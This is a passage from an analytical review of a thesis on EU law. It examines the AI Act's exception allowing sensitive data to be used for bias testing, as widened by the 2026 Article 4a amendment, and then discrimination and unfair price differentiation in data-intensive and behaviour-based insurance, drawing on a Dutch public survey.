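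Article 10(5) would not have helped, because dating apps are not on the high-risk list. Even if they had been, the cause may have been the make-up of the user base or the algorithm. Van Bekkum mentions an advertising campaign aimed at under-represented groups and a different way of showing profiles as possible remedies. Neither corrects a dataset, so both seem to fall outside the exception.

### How the 2026 amendment widened the exception

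The European Commission proposed Article 4a in November 2025 as part of a package to simplify the EU's digital rules. The proposal opened the exception to providers and deployers of all AI systems and models. Gianclaudio Malgieri, a legal scholar in Leiden, saw the proposal as useful for fighting discrimination but warned that it would also normalise highly intrusive uses of data (Leiden University, 2025).

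The EU's data protection authorities were more positive. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings together the national authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees the EU's own institutions. In *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026* (2026), adopted on 20 January, they supported the extension in principle. They reasoned that no list of high-risk systems can be complete, and that uncorrected bias may harm more people than the test does. But they objected to several parts of the draft, and the legislators accepted most of their points.

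The draft had lowered the standard from "strictly necessary" to "necessary" for providers of high-risk systems, and to "necessary and proportionate" for everyone else. The final text requires strict necessity in both cases. The EDPB and EDPS also wanted the exception to cover only the kinds of bias listed in Article 10(2)(f), and Article 4a now repeats that list. They asked for examples of systems that are not high-risk but could still do harm, and the preamble gives the example of tools that assess applications for public permits and licences. They also asked to limit the exception, outside the high-risk category, to cases where the risk is "sufficiently serious". Article 4a requires that a bias be likely to have one of the listed effects, but sets no separate threshold for how serious the effect must be.

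Finally, the EDPB and EDPS objected that the word "may" left it unclear whether the draft only permitted other organisations to test for bias or extended the duty to them. The European Union settled this with a sentence stating that paragraph 2, which widens the exception, creates no obligation to test.

Because of that sentence, an organisation that uses paragraph 2 cannot point to a duty in the AI Act, so the Act does not give it the lawful basis that Van Bekkum considered most plausible. A company will probably have to rely on its legitimate interests, which brings the problem of objections. A municipality might invoke its public task. Providers of high-risk systems will have a duty, but the amendment postponed it, along with the other main requirements for high-risk systems, to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for systems that are high-risk under product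 laws. Systems already on the market by then are exempt until their design changes significantly, although providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

Organisations have been able to use Article 4a since the amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, because it belongs to the Act's first chapter, which has applied since February 2025. According to the preamble, providers should be able to test for bias while they prepare for their later duties.

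### What remains of the three limits

Van Bekkum's paper appeared nine months before the Commission's proposal, so it does not assess Article 4a. Much of its criticism about deployers no longer applies to the new text. The Dutch employer who rents a Greek recruitment system may now collect sensitive data to test it, if all the conditions are met. Breeze may too, because paragraph 2 also covers providers and deployers of systems that are not high-risk.

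The employer and the provider still cannot pool their data, because paragraph 2 applies all the conditions of paragraph 1, including the ban on giving other parties access. The employer can test the system and tell the provider that it rejects one group twice as often as another, because a sufficiently aggregated result is no longer personal data. But the employer cannot send the provider each applicant's ethnicity, which the provider might need to retrain the model. The employer may have the data but no access to the model's inner workings. The amendment specifies that an original provider must offer technical access for testing to a company that takes over the role of provider, for example by substantially modifying a system, but it gives ordinary deployers no such right.

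Article 4a keeps the restriction to datasets only for some organisations. Paragraph 1 still refers to Article 10(2), so a provider of a high-risk system may look only for biases in its training, validation and testing data. Paragraph 2 has no such reference and allows organisations to detect and correct "possible biases" with the listed effects, wherever they originate. The preamble supports this broader reading, since it mentions biases that result from the actions of deployers, who often never see the training data. It also says that the old limitations continue to apply, and a cautious regulator could take that to include the restriction to datasets. But the article itself carries over only the "conditions and safeguards", and the restriction to datasets was part of the exception's purpose.

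If the broader reading is right, Breeze may examine its whole algorithm with sensitive data, while a company that sells recruitment software may examine only its datasets, even though its system is riskier. A company that uses its own high-risk system can avoid this limit by acting as a deployer. Permanent monitoring remains difficult for everyone, because an organisation must delete the data once it has corrected the bias and must show strict necessity each time.

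Article 4a covers AI systems and models, so it may not allow an agency to use sensitive data to test a simple, hand-made points system like DUO's for bias.

The amendment does not define bias, so the term's meaning is as unclear as before. Its list of harmful effects does not explain how a tester should determine whether a difference in numbers amounts to discrimination. De Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius note that current law has no rules for measuring discrimination in digital systems, and that the measures computer scientists use often contradict each other. Under demographic parity, Breeze would have to show the average dark-skinned and the average light-skinned user equally often. Under a measure called equity, it could show people in proportion to their popularity, so in the invented example above light-skinned users could appear about 1.4 times as often. It is not clear which measure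 fits the Institute's ban on amplifying preferences, because the ban does not specify whether an app may reproduce preferences without amplifying them.

A fixed number would not necessarily solve this. De Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius warn that companies may aim for a good score and leave the underlying harm in place. They cite Weerts and colleagues, who argued in 2023 that EU non-discrimination law is "not a decision tree" and that the trade-off between fairness and performance depends on context. This is hard to reconcile with a rule that requires organisations to explain precisely why they need someone's ethnicity. Van Bekkum hoped that supervisory authorities or a technical standard would clarify which biases providers must remove. The Commission requested such a standard in 2023, including procedures for detecting proxies. However, the standards for high-risk systems are late, and the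 European Union cites that delay as one reason for postponing the duty to test.

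## Insurance: unequal prices that discrimination law does not forbid

In 2015 the Dutch consumer organisation Consumentenbond reported that the price of car insurance could depend on the customer's house number, even on whether it was 11A or 11B. In 2022 it still found that a driver could pay up to 200 euros a year more than a next-door neighbour of the same age and gender with the same car. Van Bekkum opens the thesis with this case. A house number is not a protected characteristic, so the price difference is lawful unless it amounts to indirect discrimination.

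### How insurers set the price

Insurers sort customers into risk pools, which are groups with the same traits, and use past claims to estimate what each pool will cost. Suppose a car insurer has 1,000 customers and expects 50 claims of 2,000 euros on average. Before costs and profit, it needs 100 euros from each customer. It then finds that the 200 customers with a letter in their house number account for 16 of the expected claims and the other 800 for 34. If it splits the pool, the 200 pay 160 euros each and the 800 pay 85. The insurer collects the same total, but most customers pay 15 euros less and a minority pays 60 euros more.

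In their overview of the field, Van Bekkum, Zuiderveen Borgesius and Heskes describe two practices. The first is data-intensive underwriting, in which insurers use more data, and new kinds of data, to estimate a customer's risk. Insurers used to rely on questionnaires about things like age, smoking and type of car. They could now add web searches, bank transactions or selfies from which software estimates age, and use machine learning to find correlations that nobody had thought to look for. Insurers then sort customers into smaller risk groups, but a customer's price still depends on the group.

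The second practice is behaviour-based insurance, in which the price depends on the customer's own tracked behaviour. A device in the car may record how fast someone drives and how hard they brake, and the insurer gives careful drivers a discount. Some life insurers reward customers whose step counters show that they are active. The two practices overlap, because an insurer can also use tracking data to build group profiles. Some scholars doubt that behaviour-based prices are individual, because the insurer judges each driver by patterns found among other drivers. Van Bekkum considers them individual in the sense that a driver can change the price by driving differently.

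Neither practice has transformed the European market yet. In a 2023 survey by the EU's insurance supervisor, EIOPA, insurers mostly reported using simpler, more explainable kinds of AI. Tracked car insurance caught on early in Italy and the United Kingdom but is rare in the Netherlands. Van Bekkum did not interview insurers and acknowledges that they may use far more AI than is publicly known.

### Where discrimination law applies

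For insurance, EU directives prohibit discrimination only on the basis of gender and ethnicity, although many member states go further. Insurers in many countries could charge men and women different prices until the Court of Justice, in *Test-Achats* (2011), struck down the provision that allowed this. Using a proxy for a protected characteristic can also be direct discrimination. When a Dutch insurer excluded people living in caravans from home insurance, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights called this direct discrimination based on ethnicity, because the exclusion affected all Roma.

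Data-intensive underwriting mainly raises the risk of indirect discrimination. An insurer that prices on a newly found correlation may charge an ethnic minority more without realising it. Such discrimination can be justified only if the means are necessary, so Van Bekkum argues that insurers must compare proxies and in principle may not choose one that disadvantages an ethnic group more than those they already use. An insurer can hardly make that comparison without knowing its customers' ethnicity.

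In their overview, Van Bekkum and his two co-authors say they think behaviour-based insurance is unlikely to lead to unlawful discrimination. If men drove less carefully and paid more on average, an insurer could answer that driving style often causes accidents directly and that any man can drive more carefully. They also see no evidence that tracking puts particular ethnic groups at a disadvantage. The lack of evidence is only mildly reassuring, because the GDPR makes it hard for insurers to gather it.

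The justification also holds only if tracked behaviour predicts a driver's claim costs. The overview cites a 2017 survey by the reinsurer Swiss Re, which suggested that safer drivers file 2 to 5 per cent fewer claims, but that their average claim costs 3 per cent more than that of drivers without behaviour-based insurance. If both figures hold for the same drivers, their total cost is between 2 per cent lower and 1 per cent higher, which is weak support for a discount.

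### Four signs of unfair differentiation

Van Bekkum uses "unfair differentiation" for unequal treatment that people may find unfair even though it is based on traits the law does not protect. The idea goes back to a report that Zuiderveen Borgesius wrote for the Council of Europe in 2019, reissued as *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025). In one of its examples, a customer in a poor neighbourhood pays more for home insurance because there are many burglaries there. The overview proposes four factors that may point to unfair differentiation, as a starting point for debate.

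One factor is that a trait seems irrelevant to the customer. Sometimes the insurer does not understand the correlation either, but sometimes it can explain it. For example, an insurer might find that cars of a certain colour have more accidents because they blend in with the houses of certain cities in poor light. The customer would only see the price go up after entering the colour on a form.

Customers may also be unable to influence the trait. Hardly anyone would move house to remove the letter from their address. Van Bekkum and the co-authors use the philosopher Ronald Dworkin's distinction between the results of a deliberate gamble ("option luck") and misfortunes that nobody chose ("brute luck"). The more traits an insurer uses, the more likely a customer is to pay for brute luck.

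Insurers can also close a product to part of the population. The Dutch insurer Promovendum advertises its policies as being for people with higher education, although it does not refuse everyone else. An insurer can also exclude people through price, if it identifies the riskiest 5 per cent of drivers so accurately that they can no longer afford cover. The Dutch Association of Insurers checks every year whether groups are becoming uninsurable and had found no evidence of this when the overview appeared. How serious an exclusion is depends on the product and on whether competitors will accept the customer.

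Finally, poorer people may pay more for insurance. A Dutch life insurer wanted to charge higher prices in poorer postal codes, because people with low incomes die earlier on average. In 2014, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights told the insurer, at its request, that this was allowed because Dutch law does not protect people against discrimination based on income. At least ten EU countries do recognise socio-economic status as a protected ground. Van Bekkum sees a parallel with SyRI, which targeted poorer people more often, and suggests that outside insurance the poor may "pay more in kind", for example by living under constant suspicion.

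Behaviour-based insurance does better on the first two factors, in theory, because customers can see why careful driving matters and can change how they drive. Its effect on the other two could be good or bad. A tracker may help a young driver get affordable insurance, or show that their driving makes it unaffordable. Office workers may have more time to exercise, but mail carriers walk more. Richer customers can also more easily give up the discount to protect their privacy.

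Insurers can test for this kind of unfairness more easily than for ethnic discrimination, because income and house numbers are not sensitive data under the GDPR. An insurer may therefore check whether its poorer customers pay more, but EU non-discrimination law generally does not require it to act if they do.

### What the Dutch public finds fair

Because the definition depends on what people find unfair, applying it requires asking them. Zuiderveen Borgesius, van Bekkum and colleagues (2025), in *Discrimination and AI in Insurance*, report an online survey of 999 Dutch adults from a commercial panel. Of the 1,102 people who completed it, the researchers removed 96 who took less than four minutes and six who failed both attention checks, and one more withdrew. The sample was 51.6 per cent female, with an average age of almost 50. People with a mid-level education made up 52 per cent of the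 sample but 37 per cent of the population, so the researchers call the sample a reasonable cross-section but not fully representative.

Respondents read short descriptions of insurance practices, such as "The insurer determines the premium based on the postal code of the consumer." On a five-point scale where 3 was neutral, they rated whether the practice was fair and acceptable, whether it was logical, and whether the customer could influence the premium.

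Only tracking how someone drives and using the car's top speed scored above 3 for fairness, while all the other ways to set a premium scored below 3. The two behaviour-based examples together scored 0.58 points higher than the data-intensive ones, but entirely because of the car tracker. Respondents thought a life insurance discount for walking more than 10,000 steps a day was unfair, not very logical and hard to influence. The expectation in the overview was that customers would see such behaviour as relevant and within their control. The researchers suggest that some people may have painful legs or a busy schedule, or do strength training that a step counter misses.

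Respondents rated the use of house numbers as the least logical of the practices. Respondents who felt that customers had more influence over premiums tended to find the practices fairer. Differences in perceived influence explained 54 per cent of the variation in fairness scores, and differences in perceived logic explained 84 per cent. Both percentages seem to be based on one average score per respondent. If so, they mean that people who see more logic in insurers' practices in general also find them fairer in general, which does not prove that an insurer could make a price seem fair by explaining it. People may also have given similar answers because "logical" and "fair" sound similar in meaning.

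The pattern held less consistently for individual practices. Respondents rated the car's price as the most logical basis for a premium and as something the customer can influence, but on average they still found its use unfair. They found using top speed fair, although they rated it below 3 on both logic and influence.

Respondents rejected every product reserved for one group, with little difference between lawyers, family doctors, caregivers and unemployed people. They also objected when poorer people paid more. A burglary insurer that charged more in neighbourhoods with many burglaries scored about 1.8 for fairness, even though the description presented the higher average price for poorer people as a side effect. A life insurer that deliberately charged more in poorer neighbourhoods, and so also charged people with a migration background more, scored about 2.0.

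Zuiderveen Borgesius and colleagues did not ask people for their reasons. They also warn of a possible "fairness paradox", in which someone condemns step-counter insurance in a survey and then buys it because it is cheaper. The scenarios quoted in the paper also omit who would pay if the insurer ignored the trait. In the invented example above, the other 800 customers would each pay 15 euros more if the surcharge for letters were abolished, and some of them might then find the surcharge fairer.

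The results are also hard for an insurer to act on. Most fairness metrics compare outcomes between groups, so an insurer could use them to detect that poorer people pay more, but not that a trait seems illogical. Van Bekkum recommends an independent survey once an insurer has settled on a few traits, but admits that such surveys take time and money.

### What the AI Act covers

The AI Act applies to all sectors. It treats AI systems as high-risk if they assess risks and set prices for life and health insurance, but not if they do so for car insurance. Van Bekkum says insurers lobbied successfully for this limit. The Dutch financial regulator AFM has warned about the effects of AI in all types of insurance, mainly where the price depends on behaviour.

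In the summary of the thesis, Van Bekkum writes that the Act "focuses only on bias that leads to illegal discrimination" and so does not necessarily require insurers to address unfair differentiation. The quoted claim is too narrow. Article 10(2)(f), which the thesis quotes, also covers bias that affects health, safety or fundamental rights. Any one of these effects is enough, so a provider may have to address a bias that no discrimination directive prohibits. Suppose a health insurer's training data include very few patients with a rare disease, and the system therefore overestimates their costs and prices them out. The EU directives on insurance might not help these patients, but the bias could well affect their health. One could even argue that the Article covers bias against poor people, because the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights prohibits discrimination based on property and social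 origin.

The second part of the claim is more convincing. Article 10 does not cover car insurance, and a surcharge for having a letter in an address does not clearly harm any fundamental right. It is also unclear whether an accurate correlation is a bias. If poorer people die earlier, a dataset that reflects this contains no error. Article 4a now allows car insurers to use sensitive data to test for bias, but does not require them to do so.

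The ban on social scoring in Article 5 could reach further, because it does not depend on the high-risk list. It prohibits AI systems that score people over time on their social behaviour or personal characteristics, if the score leads to unfavourable treatment in an unrelated context, or to treatment that is unjustified or disproportionate. A life insurer that raised prices because of someone's shopping habits might come close to breaching the ban. A car insurer that tracks driving seems less likely to breach it, since the data and the price concern the same activity. Van Bekkum writes only that the ban could "perhaps" affect underwriting, legally or politically, and leaves the question to later research.

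Van Bekkum mentions biometrics only to note that rules on biometric identification could affect insurance in which a company monitors whether the customer smokes. Emotion detection appears in a footnote as a possible source of data. None of the four papers in the thesis is about either subject.

### Whether insurance needs its own rules

Van Bekkum argues for sector-specific rules because the same trait can mean different things in different markets. An energy company may have a good reason to price by postal code, because delivering energy costs more in some regions than in others. Survey respondents saw no such reason for car insurers to do so. A general law cannot easily make this distinction. Van Bekkum also wants legislators to clarify which biases are so harmful that insurers may collect sensitive data to correct them.

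Adding traits to the list of protected characteristics would be simpler, but Van Bekkum doubts that it would work. In Radboud University's *Consumers consider price discrimination by insurers to be unfair*, he calls a proposal to protect income "merely treating the symptoms", since an algorithm will always find other traits on which to differentiate. This is a good objection to banning the use of house-number letters one by one, but it is less convincing for income, because a ban on indirect discrimination would also cover proxies that put poorer people at a disadvantage.

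The thesis also contains several arguments against acting too soon. The public dislikes nearly every practice in the survey, so a legislator who tried to ban whatever people find unfair would have no clear limit on what to ban. Insurers have traditionally been free to choose their customers and prices within limits. The two practices are also spreading slowly, which gives regulators time. But Van Bekkum notes that a large technology company could enter the market and force insurers to change faster.

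Van Bekkum is not entirely consistent about whether legislators should introduce sector-specific rules. In the Dutch summary of the thesis, he calls on legislators and regulators to develop them. In the concluding chapter, he more cautiously discusses such rules as the best option *if* legislators intervene, and argues that they first need far more insight from other disciplines. The cautious position fits the research better, because he did not examine the sector's existing rules in detail. The Insurance Distribution Directive already requires insurers to put new products through an approval process, and he thinks it could require them to explain better why they use a certain trait. It is hard to know how large the gap in the law is until someone works out what the directive requires of insurers that base prices on house numbers.
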